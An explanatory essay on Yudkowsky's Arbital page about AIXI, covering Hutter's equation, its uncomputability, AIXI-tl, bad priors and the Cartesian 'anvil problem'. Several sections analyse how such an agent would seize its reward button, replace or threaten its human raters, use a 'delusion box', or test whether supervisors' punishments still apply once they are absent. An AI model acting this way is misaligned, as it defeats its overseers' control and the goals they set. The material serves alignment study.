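# The Arbital page on AIXI and the limits of unbounded Cartesian agent models

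## What the Arbital page says and how AIXI works

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and learns to collect as much reward from them as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in a technical report in March 2000. It combines an older theory of prediction, which gives simpler explanations more weight, with an older theory of decision, in which an agent takes the action with the highest expected payoff. No computer can run AIXI, so its uses are mostly theoretical. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats the theory around AIXI, under the name Universal AI, as the endpoint of the whole range of machine intelligence.

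AIXI is also discussed in the literature on the risks of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a short page on it for the website Arbital, presenting it as the ideal case to understand before turning to more realistic agents. AIXI is not part of the world it reasons about, and interacts with that world only by receiving percepts and sending out actions. Yudkowsky's page only names this as a problem. People who know the mathematics well disagree about how serious the problem is and what could replace AIXI as the ideal.

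### The page and its history

Yudkowsky and a co-founder started Arbital in January 2015 to build a better Wikipedia, in which each page would explain a single concept. The co-founder's retrospective, *Arbital postmortem*, dates the private beta for MIRI to the end of that year and says that MIRI's staff took many more months to start using it. The AIXI page is dated 4 August 2015, so Yudkowsky wrote it when the site had hardly any other authors. He updated it on 31 March 2016. The project ended in 2017, and in February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a discussion forum with much the same readership, moved the public pages there (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*). The LessWrong copy, Yudkowsky and Muhia's *AIXI*, shows a last edit on 6 October 2017. It has the main paragraph and some links for further reading, but not the original's tagline and technical summary.

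The main paragraph has fewer than 200 words. Yudkowsky calls AIXI "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", comparing it to the idealised balls of introductory physics, which are unrealistic but which students must be able to picture to follow the harder cases. He then sketches how AIXI predicts and chooses. He closes by claiming that, to a first approximation, AIXI could solve every ordinary problem that any human or "intergalactic civilization" could solve, and that if it existed it "could tear apart a god like tinfoil". The tagline, in the same tone, describes a way to build an "(evil) superintelligent AI" out of "unlimited computing power and one page of Python code".

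In the more exact technical summary, Yudkowsky describes AIXI as combining Solomonoff induction, expected utility maximisation and a "Cartesian" division between agent and environment. Two of the four things he says it illustrates are unbounded analysis, the study of what a program would do with an unphysically large amount of computing power, and the Cartesian boundary problem, which is that the agent stands outside its environment.

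The other two concern goals. According to the Orthogonality Thesis, arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. AIXI illustrates this because its definition treats rewards as bare numbers. An operator could reward curing diseases or causing them without changing how AIXI predicts and plans. That is presumably the point of "(evil)" in the tagline, since no term in the definition refers to anybody's welfare. But AIXI maximises the numbers themselves, whatever the operator meant by them, so it has a motive to take over whatever produces them. This is the last item on the list, seizing control of a reward signal. In an earlier draft, which survives in the edit history on LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote "shorting out on" a reward signal. The later wording suggests an agent that acts on the world to secure its rewards, rather than one that malfunctions.

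Hutter had considered the same possibility and thought it less likely. In his 2003 account of the theory, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he grants that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and that AIXI might hack its reward feedback directly. He expects AIXI to resist the hacking, as most people resist hard drugs, because it would be bad for its survival in the long term. This reply is weak because it works only if seizing the signal shortens the agent's life, and an agent that could both seize the signal and protect itself would lose nothing. It also depends on AIXI being able to foresee its own death, which is disputed.

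### From prediction to action

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), the agent and its environment interact in numbered cycles. In cycle *k*, the agent produces an action and the environment responds with a percept, which consists of an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward (a number). A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. Hutter models both the agent and the environment as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts, and each also has a private work tape that the other cannot access. The private tapes are a literal Cartesian boundary, since the environment can affect the agent's calculations only by sending percepts.

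An agent that knew how its environment worked would only have to calculate the expected total reward of every policy and follow the best one. Hutter calls this agent AIμ, where μ stands for the true probabilities of the percepts, and says there is nothing remarkable about it. For the hard case, where μ is unknown, Hutter replaces μ with a universal mixture of hypotheses, written ξ (the Greek letter xi), which gives the agent the name AIξ, or AIXI.

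The mixture is an extension of Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s. Take a universal machine *U*, one that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. A particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2 to the minus ℓ. Adding up these weights for every program *p* whose output starts with the string *x* gives the prior probability of *x*:

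$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another has 1/1,024 of its weight. A string of a million ones has a very short program and therefore a comparatively high probability, while a typical random string of the same length has no program much shorter than itself and therefore a probability close to zero.

AIXI learns by eliminating programs. When a program's output contradicts the data, AIXI drops it from the sum, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. This is the simplest form of Bayesian updating, because each deterministic program gives the data a probability of either 1 or 0. AIXI doesn't need to handle randomness separately, because a noisy source is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

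If the data come from a computable source, and a predictor given that source in advance would make *E* errors, Solomonoff induction is guaranteed to make at most *E* plus a term of order √*E*. The method depends on the choice of universal machine *U*. Changing *U* changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large.

For an agent, the programs must take actions as input and give percepts as output. With that change, Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the whole of AIXI in one line:

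$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- *k* is the present cycle and *m* is the last cycle that counts, the horizon.
- *a*, *o* and *r* with a subscript are the action, the observation and the reward of that cycle.
- *q* is a program for the universal machine *U*, and stands for one hypothesis about the environment. *U*(*q*, *a*₁..*a*ₘ) is the series of percepts that *q* returns for that series of actions.
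- ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q* in bits, so the last term is its weight.
- Σ is a sum over the possibilities written beneath it, max is the highest value that any choice of action gives, and arg max is the action that gives it.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the actual past followed by one imagined future. The square bracket is the reward that future would bring. The alternating operators then work back from cycle *m* to the present, averaging over the percepts that might arrive and choosing the best action at each point in light of them. According to Yudkowsky's technical summary, AIXI assumes that its "future selves" will update and maximise in the same way. The weights do not add up to 1, but this doesn't change which action is best, because dividing them all by the total weight of the actual past would scale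 every option equally.

A short horizon can make such an agent fail. In Hutter's example, an agent plays a series of chess games and receives a reward only when it wins. If it maximised only the next reward, it would play very badly, because almost no move earns an immediate reward.

### An example with two programs

Suppose only two programs still fit the history, and one is 2 bits shorter than the other. The shorter program has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The agent has two buttons. Pressing left gives a reward of 0.5 every time under both programs. Pressing right gives a reward of 0 under the shorter program and 1 under the longer one.

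With *m* steps to go, always pressing left earns 0.5*m*. Suppose that the agent tries right first. With probability 0.8 it gets nothing, strikes out the longer program and presses left for the remaining *m* − 1 steps. With probability 0.2 it gets 1, strikes out the shorter program and presses right to the end, for a total of *m*. The expected reward is

$$0.8\times 0.5(m-1)+0.2\,m = 0.6\,m-0.4$$

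This exceeds 0.5*m* once *m* is greater than 4. At *m* = 4 the two plans tie at 2. At *m* = 5 trying right is worth 2.6 and staying with left is worth 2.5, so AIXI explores.

The agent explores because of the order of the operators, without anyone adding a preference for exploration. It chooses its second action after receiving the first percept, so the choice can depend on that percept. In this example, an agent that had to fix all its actions in advance would never press right. Pressing right once and left thereafter would earn it 0.5*m* − 0.3, which is always less than 0.5*m*.

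The same arithmetic can also keep AIXI ignorant for ever. If the shorter program instead predicts that one press of right ends all reward permanently, trying right is worth only 0.2*m*, which is less than the 0.5*m* for pressing left at every horizon. AIXI therefore keeps pressing left, and since both programs make the same predictions about left, it never learns whether pressing right would end all reward. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, Leike (2016) proves that this kind of failure is general, with unlucky or hostile choices of the prior making AIXI misbehave drastically. Since the prior depends on the universal machine *U*, Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI could solve any problem a civilisation could solve requires a reasonable choice of *U*, a condition his page lacks.

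### What running AIXI would take

The difficulty is in the last sum of the equation, which covers infinitely many programs, including some that will run forever without producing the next percept. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that always answers this question correctly. Yudkowsky's technical summary calls for a "high-level" halting oracle. The levels arise because a machine with a halting oracle has its own halting problem, which only a stronger oracle can solve, and so on without end.

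Hutter at first put AIXI near the bottom of this ladder. In the 2009 paper, and again in the survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), he called its actions limit-computable. An ordinary program can compute a limit-computable function by producing a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though nobody can tell when it has settled. These are exactly the functions that a machine with an ordinary halting oracle could compute outright.

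Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that this was too optimistic, at least for an AIXI with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards (later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite). They found two obstacles. First, either action will do when two have exactly the same value, but it is difficult to establish that they are tied. Second, the usual definition of value for an infinite horizon is conditional on the agent surviving forever, which adds another layer of uncomputability. They could guarantee only that an oracle two levels above the ordinary one is enough for this version.

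Leike and Hutter's result for the one-line equation, which has a fixed last cycle *m*, is less definite than their abstract suggests. An oracle one level above the ordinary one is enough for this equation, and the lower bound they prove is too weak to rule out Hutter's original claim. As a remedy, they propose an agent that accepts an expected reward within some small margin ε of the best. This agent is limit-computable, even with an infinite horizon, provided value is defined step by step in a suitable way. They care about limit computability because they think an ideal that no ordinary computer can approach would be useless as a guide to practical research.

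"One page of Python" describes the length of the program but not the machine needed to run it. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, compares the case with chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon gave a formula for perfect play, and a short program could carry it out on a "hypercomputer", which the dialogue defines as an ideal machine that runs any finite computation immediately. Chess is finite, so Shannon's program lacks only speed. AIXI needs more than speed, because its sum is infinite and includes programs that never stop. A page of Python could hold the nested loops of the equation, and Python could even serve as the universal machine *U*, but the code would also have to call a halting oracle, which no computer can do. The tagline is therefore true only if "unlimited computing power" includes the oracle.

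### AIXI-tl, and how the Arbital description differs

Hutter wanted a version of AIXI that a finite machine could run, at least in principle. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains two attempts, and the difference between them matters for understanding the Arbital page.

Hutter first keeps AIXI's design but admits only environments whose programs have at most *l* bits and run within time *t*. The resulting agent is computable, and Hutter shows that, within those bounds, it should do as well as any agent that knows the true environment and plans by brute force. But he rejects it because brute-force planning is a terrible method. For example, a chess program that searches every line of play within a reasonable time is a very poor player. He calls an agent with a guarantee only against such competitors "practically useless".

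Hutter built AIXI-tl instead. The bounds *l* and *t* now apply to policies, which are programs for choosing actions. In every cycle, each candidate policy must supply an action and an estimate of the reward it will go on to earn. A policy could get selected by overestimating its reward, so Hutter admits only those with a formal proof that their estimates never exceed their true expected reward. The procedure has these steps.

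1. Write out every string up to a chosen proof length, and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself.
2. Discard the programs longer than *l* bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far. Any program that takes longer than *t* gets an estimate of zero.
4. Carry out the action of the program with the highest estimate, receive the next percept, and go back to step 3.

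There are about 2^*l* programs of *l* bits, so each cycle takes time of order *t*·2^*l*. If *l* is 100 bits, the length of about twelve typed characters, that is some 10³⁰ programs per cycle. The search for proofs happens only once, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, and Hutter expects it to take far longer than the rest of the computation. He proves that AIXI-tl does at least as well, measured by these justified estimates, as any policy within the bounds that has a short enough proof. AIXI-tl will ignore even an excellent policy if the proof of its worth is too long or doesn't exist.

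None of this produced a usable program, and in his 2012 survey Hutter called AIXI-tl "still computationally intractable". The approximation he praised there, MC-AIXI-CTW, instead combines a method from data compression with a search technique from computer Go. It learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being told the rules.

Yudkowsky's technical summary describes AIXI-tl as a variant that considers only hypotheses shorter than *l* that a machine can compute within time *t*. His separate page on AIXI-tl, which LessWrong also hosts, gives the same account in one sentence. He is right in both places that a finite but unphysically large computer would be enough, but his description of the construction differs from Hutter's. "Hypotheses" on the AIXI page are explanations of how actions and percepts lead to rewards, so Yudkowsky is describing the bounded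 set of environments that Hutter tried and gave up. Hutter's AIXI-tl bounds the policies instead. The standard for judging them is the expected reward, which no estimate may exceed. This is still an average over all the programs that AIXI would weigh, including those far too long or too slow for AIXI-tl to run.

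## The case for studying an agent that cannot be built

Yudkowsky defends the study of AIXI as a case of unbounded analysis, a method he explains elsewhere on Arbital. His main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe rightly concluded that it had a human player inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas nothing about a chess position determines what the opponent will do next.

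Shannon's exhaustive search of 1950 shows what Poe was missing. A program can consider every move the opponent might make, so it doesn't need to know which one is coming. It follows every possible game to the end and then works backwards. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. The search is finite because a game counts as drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but it would take far too long on any real computer. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until 1997. That took several new ideas, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

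An unbounded solution may be decades away from a usable one. But Yudkowsky thinks that someone who lacks even an unbounded solution is confused about what the work consists of. Any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one, so someone who cannot describe a program for the unlimited computer cannot describe one for the real computer either. A faster machine would not have helped Poe. Yudkowsky thought AI alignment was in the same state, since nobody knew how to write a program that would be a nice AI even on a computer too large to exist.

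He also uses this standard to expose solutions that only look formal. He imagines a philosopher who defines the ideal chess player as the one that picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and gives that quantity a symbol. Anyone who tries to write the function that computes it will see that the definition doesn't say how. AIXI avoids this problem because, although it needs a halting oracle, mathematicians know exactly what one would do.

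The argument does not show that people must find the unbounded solution first. Engineers can build a working system by trial and error and understand it later, if at all. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of AIXI has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, and they expect that superintelligence may arrive before theorists have unified its foundations. But trial and error is a worse way to learn what a very capable system will try to do, because some errors could be irreversible.

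### Other unrealistic assumptions

Yudkowsky separates unlimited computing power from four other common simplifications: that the agent knows its environment perfectly, that it can simulate all of it, that the two take turns (so the world waits while the agent thinks), and that the agent is Cartesian. AIXI has to learn what its environment is like, so it drops the assumption of perfect knowledge but keeps the other three.

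Shannon's program relies on all four assumptions, but he lost very little by making them because they are nearly true in chess. The rules are fixed and known, the players take turns, and no legal move can damage a player's brain. A robot in a laboratory has none of these guarantees. The chess analogy is therefore a good defence of AIXI's unlimited computing power but a much weaker one of its Cartesian boundary.

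Yudkowsky himself warns that an unbounded analysis can simplify away what made the problem confusing. His example is an agent that wants to build a successor with the same goals. With unlimited computing power, the agent could simulate the successor and check what it does. But an agent can only simulate something smaller than itself, so every generation would have to be weaker than the last. The analysis would skip the interesting question of how an agent could have good reason to trust a successor at least as capable as itself. Yudkowsky considers it a bad sign when a paper with an unbounded analysis is very easy to write. He recommends stating exactly what the model left out and requiring the next attempt to include it. AIXI covers learning about an unknown world but leaves out the agent's own place in it.

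### The reward signal

Yudkowsky calls AIXI a watershed for alignment theory because it was the first complete specification of an unbounded agent, though only a Cartesian one. When a critic predicts that an informally described AI would behave badly, its designer can always reply that he meant something else. Hutter's equation is precise enough to rule out that reply, so critics could work out what the agent would do and judge the definition by that behavior.

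AIXI receives its reward as part of a percept, so whatever produces the reward, such as a sensor or a person with a button, belongs to the environment. Suppose the person presses the button whenever the agent cures a patient. Once AIXI has learned how the button works, it can predict that curing patients earns a reward each time the person notices and approves, while seizing the button earns the maximum reward at every step. Since AIXI maximizes only expected reward, it will seize the button if it considers that plan likely enough to succeed. It doesn't need to know that it has a body, because the button is on the environment's side of the Cartesian boundary.

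According to LessWrong's entry on the *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind about AIXI before researchers analysed it formally in 2011. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) argues that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can only produce real-world agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Since people want other things, such agents would often work against them. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) gives the example of an agent that depends on human users for its reward and will try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism.

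Also in 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, estimated when an AIXI-like agent would make the switch. Their "delusion box" is any part of the environment that lets the agent rewrite its percepts before they arrive. Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to there being such a box, and *r̄* the average reward it expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because a working box pays 1 at every step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P*·*r̄* + (1 − *P*), which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

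$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If the agent can earn half of the possible reward without the box, it will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If it can earn nine-tenths, it may wait until it is 91% sure. Ring and Orseau argue for this but do not prove it, and they assume that the agent has already explored enough to believe in the box.

They also compared agents that predict and plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they value and how far ahead they look. This expresses the Orthogonality Thesis as an equation. One agent seeks reward, one seeks a fixed goal defined by its observations, one tries to predict its observations correctly, and one seeks knowledge. All except the knowledge-seeker would use the delusion box. The knowledge-seeker would not use it constantly, because it has little to learn from observations it wrote itself.

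The reward argument complicates the disease example that illustrates the thesis, because the operator's choice of task guides AIXI only while that task is the best way to get reward. A designer who wants the agent to have a different goal must replace the reward term in the equation. Dewey proposed doing this with "value learners", which try to satisfy a utility function they don't know at first. The designers specify what counts as evidence about that function.

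Hutter's published view has moved toward his critics'. In 2003 he expected AIXI to resist hacking its reward, but Everitt and Hutter (2016) write in *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* that reinforcement learning works badly for generally intelligent agents because it gives them an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) add in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* that nobody could make AIXI solve arbitrary tasks, because it would eventually turn to hijacking its reward. This limits Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI could solve any problem a civilisation could solve, since AIXI might be able to solve such a problem but its owners could not rely on it to do so.

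Muehlhauser and Hibbard say that the result does not depend on infinite computing power and also holds for finitely computable variants of AIXI. It would matter less if it applied only to agents with infinite computing power. They compare this work to spaceflight research before Sputnik, when researchers studied machines that nobody could yet build. As they recognise, the comparison fits only the finite variants, because the early rocket scientists were studying machines that the laws of physics allow.

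One of Yudkowsky's reasons for studying the problem on paper has weakened. He thought the AI programs of his day were poorly suited to demonstrating problems like this one, but by 2018 Victoria Krakovna had compiled a list, cited by Cohen and colleagues, of real programs that had "hacked" their objectives. AIXI is no longer needed to show that such behaviour occurs, but it is still a clear way to explain why a better optimiser would not stop behaving like this.

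### Is AIXI the right ideal?

Calling AIXI an ideal suggests that it is in some sense the best possible agent. Hutter proved that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard points out that this is a weak guarantee. Nobody would choose a car driven by a newly started AIXI over one driven by Google's self-driving system, which already contains a lot of information about roads. AIXI is still Pareto optimal, because Google's system would do worse in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

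The guarantee is even weaker than this, since Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, including the policy of pressing the same button forever. If a rival beats any given policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Another computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 forever after any other. The rival does worse there, so it does not Pareto dominate the first policy. Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments".

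Their other main result concerns the choice of the universal machine *U*, and so of the prior. They show that a bad choice can make AIXI follow any computable policy π, however foolish, for as long as π brings in a little reward. The construction starts from an ordinary universal mixture ξ and adds one environment, ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly like ξ. After the first departure from π, it pays 0 for ever, which they call "hell". The new mixture is

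$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, the agent considers ν a hundred times as likely as ξ, so it is about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. Disobeying is then worth less than 0.01, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result. AIXI will obey π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. As in the example with two buttons, experience never corrects the mistake. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

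Their example is a game that gives a reward of 1 for every correctly predicted bit. If π gets only every third bit right, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior will also get only a third right, which is worse than guessing at random.

Solomonoff induction doesn't have this problem. A predictor receives the next bit whatever it guessed, so a poor choice of *U* causes only a limited number of extra errors. But an agent's actions determine what it sees, so AIXI may never see the evidence that would correct its beliefs. It is also hard to rule out the bad machines by requiring *U* to be similar to some standard machine, which somebody would still have to choose. The bounds in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* imply that a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Translation in the other direction can also take few extra bits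 if π is simple.

Forcing the agent to explore helps. BayesExp, an agent that the AI researcher Tor Lattimore designed, makes extra exploratory moves. In the long run it performs, on average, as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, whatever the choice of *U*. But to do this, it must try things that it has good reason to think are dangerous. It can also fall into an inescapable trap and still meet this guarantee, because behaving optimally inside a trap is easy.

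Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, thinks that these results are natural and do little to undermine AIXI. In his view, the choice of *U* encodes knowledge, and no prior represents pure ignorance. An agent that believes exploring is too risky is reasonable not to explore. AIXI still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, as Hutter had proved, and its owners can correct its other beliefs by giving it a suitable history of actions and percepts as data.

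The last suggestion would work against the dogmatic prior above, because a single record of someone departing from π and receiving a reward would refute ν. But someone has to take that risk for the agent and know which false belief needs correcting. Wyeth's reply also makes AIXI a less convincing model of how to start from nothing and succeed anywhere, which is how people often describe it, though it remains a good model of how to act on a given set of beliefs with unlimited computing power. The reward argument also depends on the prior, since an AIXI with the wrong one might never touch the button because it expects that doing so would lead to hell.

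### AIXI as an upper limit

The same issue affects the most prominent recent use of AIXI. In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues, including Wyeth, used it as the upper limit on machine intelligence. They measure intelligence by the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. They define human-level AI as about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as able to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. No computable agent can match it, but some algorithms, so far impractical, get closer to it as their computing power grows.

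They claim only that AIXI gets the highest average reward, not the highest reward in every environment. AIXI is a learning method, so it is fair to compare it with the method used to train a language model, or to compare the finished model with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. A specialised system may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark, but AIXI will eventually win as the range of tasks grows. They also suggest that training a large model to predict internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of universal prediction, to which AIXI's design would add explicit planning. They think this gives some reason to believe that current methods could lead to superintelligence, though they call the argument incomplete.

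The limit depends on *U*, however. Genewein and colleagues allow that the choice of machine may matter in practice, though they note that people often treat it as irrelevant. Leike and Hutter had gone further, showing that for any version of AIXI, there is another universal machine by whose scoring that AIXI earns almost nothing while other policies earn almost the maximum. By yet another machine's scoring, doing nothing is close to the most intelligent policy. The top of the scale therefore changes with *U*, and the scale is only informative about superintelligence on Earth if the environments that *U* makes simple are reasonably like ours. Genewein and colleagues suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training on it, which is similar to Wyeth's remedy.

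Another shortcoming on their list, which more data would not fix, is that none of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI. This is because AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable.

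## Can AIXI learn that it can be damaged?

An agent that cannot represent a world that contains itself may be unable to learn that the world can damage it. *Cartesian agent-environment boundary* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates this with a mushroom and an anvil. A person who eats a psychedelic mushroom has strange sensations, but the drug also alters the computations with which that person thinks. Dropping an anvil on one's own head is the extreme case. As the companion page *Cartesian agent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) explains, the anvil causes pain and also destroys whatever does the computing, so no further sensations arrive. Humans are vulnerable to both because they are made of the same atoms as everything around them. A Cartesian agent's universe can only send it percepts in a fixed format, so neither event can happen to it. Hutter's two machines, with their private work tapes, have this arrangement.

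People often predict from this that AIXI, if somebody managed to run it inside a real robot, would eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened, which is known as the anvil problem. Wyeth thinks this could happen but says he has never seen a rigorous argument for the prediction. Even if AIXI failed to learn to protect itself, it wouldn't necessarily destroy itself.

Yudkowsky's page on unbounded analysis makes the less disputable claim that nobody has an unbounded solution for an agent that can take drugs or drop anvils on itself. If only percepts and actions cross the boundary between agent and environment, a simple program would behave superintelligently on a large enough computer. A designer could hide the gap by saying that the agent adds a "residual term" to its expected reward for the value of everything an action does to the agent's own processing and hardware. But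 like the "ideal goodness" of a chess move, this term only names a missing part of the program, because the designer hasn't said how to compute it.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, by producing estimates that rise towards the right answer. Choosing an action is harder. If a program estimates the values of two actions in this way, and its current figures are 0.61 and 0.58, it can't determine which action is better, because the second figure may still rise past the first. AIXI's choices therefore belong to a higher level of uncomputability than anything in its hypothesis class. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), this means that if one AIXI's environment may contain another AIXI, the true environment is not among those the first one considers.

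This alone doesn't show that AIXI would be careless with anvils. People can't predict their own brains exactly either. AIXI's hypothesis class also includes a rough, computable description of a robot that behaves much like AIXI.

The more serious difficulty is that every program in the sum takes AIXI's actions as input. One such program might simulate the whole robot, including its chip. When the simulated anvil lands on the simulated chip, the equation still supplies the best action for the next step, and the program still returns a percept. The damage to the simulated chip doesn't affect which action the equation supplies. The program can predict that the action will have no effect, but it can't predict that the agent will fail to choose it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game,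 who watches a screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player.

### Training AIXI to fear the anvil

Rob Bensinger wrote *The Problem with AIXI* as a dialogue between himself, arguing partly on Yudkowsky's behalf, and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia first suggests giving AIXI better data by having a scanner report the states of the agent's transistors as percepts. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's reports but would still assume that its future actions will follow from everything it now remembers, because that assumption is built into its equation.

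Xia then proposes training. A supervisor lowers the reward a little whenever AIXI starts to lift the anvil, so that it learns to leave anvils alone without needing to understand death. Bensinger replies that some dangers give no warning. A robot can easily be trained to avoid all cliffs, but one that rescues climbers has to work on them, where one wrong movement is fatal. AIXI would also learn only what its supervisors think is deadly, so it would not avoid dangers they had overlooked. Even after small punishments near the edge, it could still expect a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. And AIXI would notice that the punishments come from a hand near a button, so when the hand was gone, it would have reason to test whether going near the edge was still punished.

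People can also learn from the deaths of others, because they see themselves as the same kind of creature. AIXI could work out what an anvil does to a human brain or to another robot, but Bensinger argues that it would have no reason to apply the result to itself.

Bensinger's most technical objection concerns simplicity. Xia proposes letting the programs halt, or adding a special symbol for death, after which a program can output only that symbol. Bensinger replies that for every program that reproduces AIXI's history and then outputs "death" forever, a shorter one reproduces the same history and continues as before. Xia points to the series 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, which continues naturally with 2 and then an endless run of zeros. Bensinger doubts that a robot's memories will resemble that series, because in the robot's experience every run of zeros has ended and every punishment has stopped.

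This argument doesn't hold for every kind of damage. If engineers have often unplugged AIXI's camera and the image has gone black each time, the shortest program for that history probably treats the camera as a device that works only when it is intact and connected. That program also predicts a black image after an anvil flattens the camera, without a special rule about death. A program would need an exception to predict normal vision instead. The same reasoning applies to the motors and the reward receiver, but not to an anvil that hits only the chip. The camera and motors would still work, and AIXI would have no evidence from its experience so far that its choices were about to stop reaching them.

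### The specialist's reply

Bensinger also published a response from an anonymous specialist on AIXI, who imagines the agent running on a "fantastic chip" inside a robot. The specialist sees no real distinction between receiving no more percepts and receiving the same percept forever, such as a black image with the worst possible reward. AIXI already considers every computable environment that behaves this way, so it doesn't need a separate concept of death.

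The specialist treats tampering similarly. Suppose that after step 718, whenever AIXI chooses action 1, the robot does what action 2 used to do. AIXI will believe it took action 1 and will see the wrong arm move. This is another environment that AIXI can learn about like any other. If the change follows no computable rule, AIXI can't understand it, but neither can any computable agent.

AIXI may still drop the anvil before it has learned that this is a bad idea. The specialist replies that every learner runs that risk, and that designers could raise AIXI much as adults raise children, with the advantage that AIXI explores no more than is rational. Bensinger had taken the fact that humans do not drop anvils on their own heads as a sign that a better design exists. One of his readers answered that the reader's own children would have died or been maimed long ago by that sort of mistake if their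 parents hadn't been watching.

The reply works well for a crossed wire but less well for damage to the chip's memory. If an accident erases last week's percepts, the chip will go on solving Hutter's equation, but for the wrong history. In general, no program can compute what AIXI would do after a different history, so the erasure does not change the chip's actions in a computable way. AIXI could at best model the result approximately, perhaps as noise.

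Even if the hypothesis class contains a suitable environment, AIXI must give it enough weight. Suppose that the right button in the earlier two-button example now drops the anvil. If the program with weight 0.8 is harmless, meaning that pressing the right button merely gives no reward, AIXI will drop the anvil when more than four steps remain. It will never do so if the program with that weight is deadly, meaning that one press ends all reward.

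AIXI does not have to be that sure of the danger. Let the deadly program have weight *d* and the harmless one the rest of the 0.8, while the program that promises a reward of 1 for every press of right keeps its 0.2. Dropping the anvil is then worth

$$0.2\,m + 0.5\,(0.8-d)(m-1)$$

Once *d* reaches 0.2, this is less than the 0.5*m* for pressing left, whatever the horizon. So with these rewards, a 20% chance of permanent damage is enough to keep AIXI away from the anvil.

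As before, pressing left can't change the relative weights of these programs, so any difference has to come from the prior or from other experience that bears on anvils. Bensinger doubts that a Cartesian agent could ever have the right experience, but AIXI's defenders think engineers could provide it.

### Death as missing probability

Some of the programs that AIXI weighs stop producing percepts at some point, so the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. For an environment ν, a history *h* and an action *a*, it is

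$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where the sum runs over all possible percepts *e*. If they add up to 0.9, the agent has a 10% chance of receiving nothing and so of never acting again.

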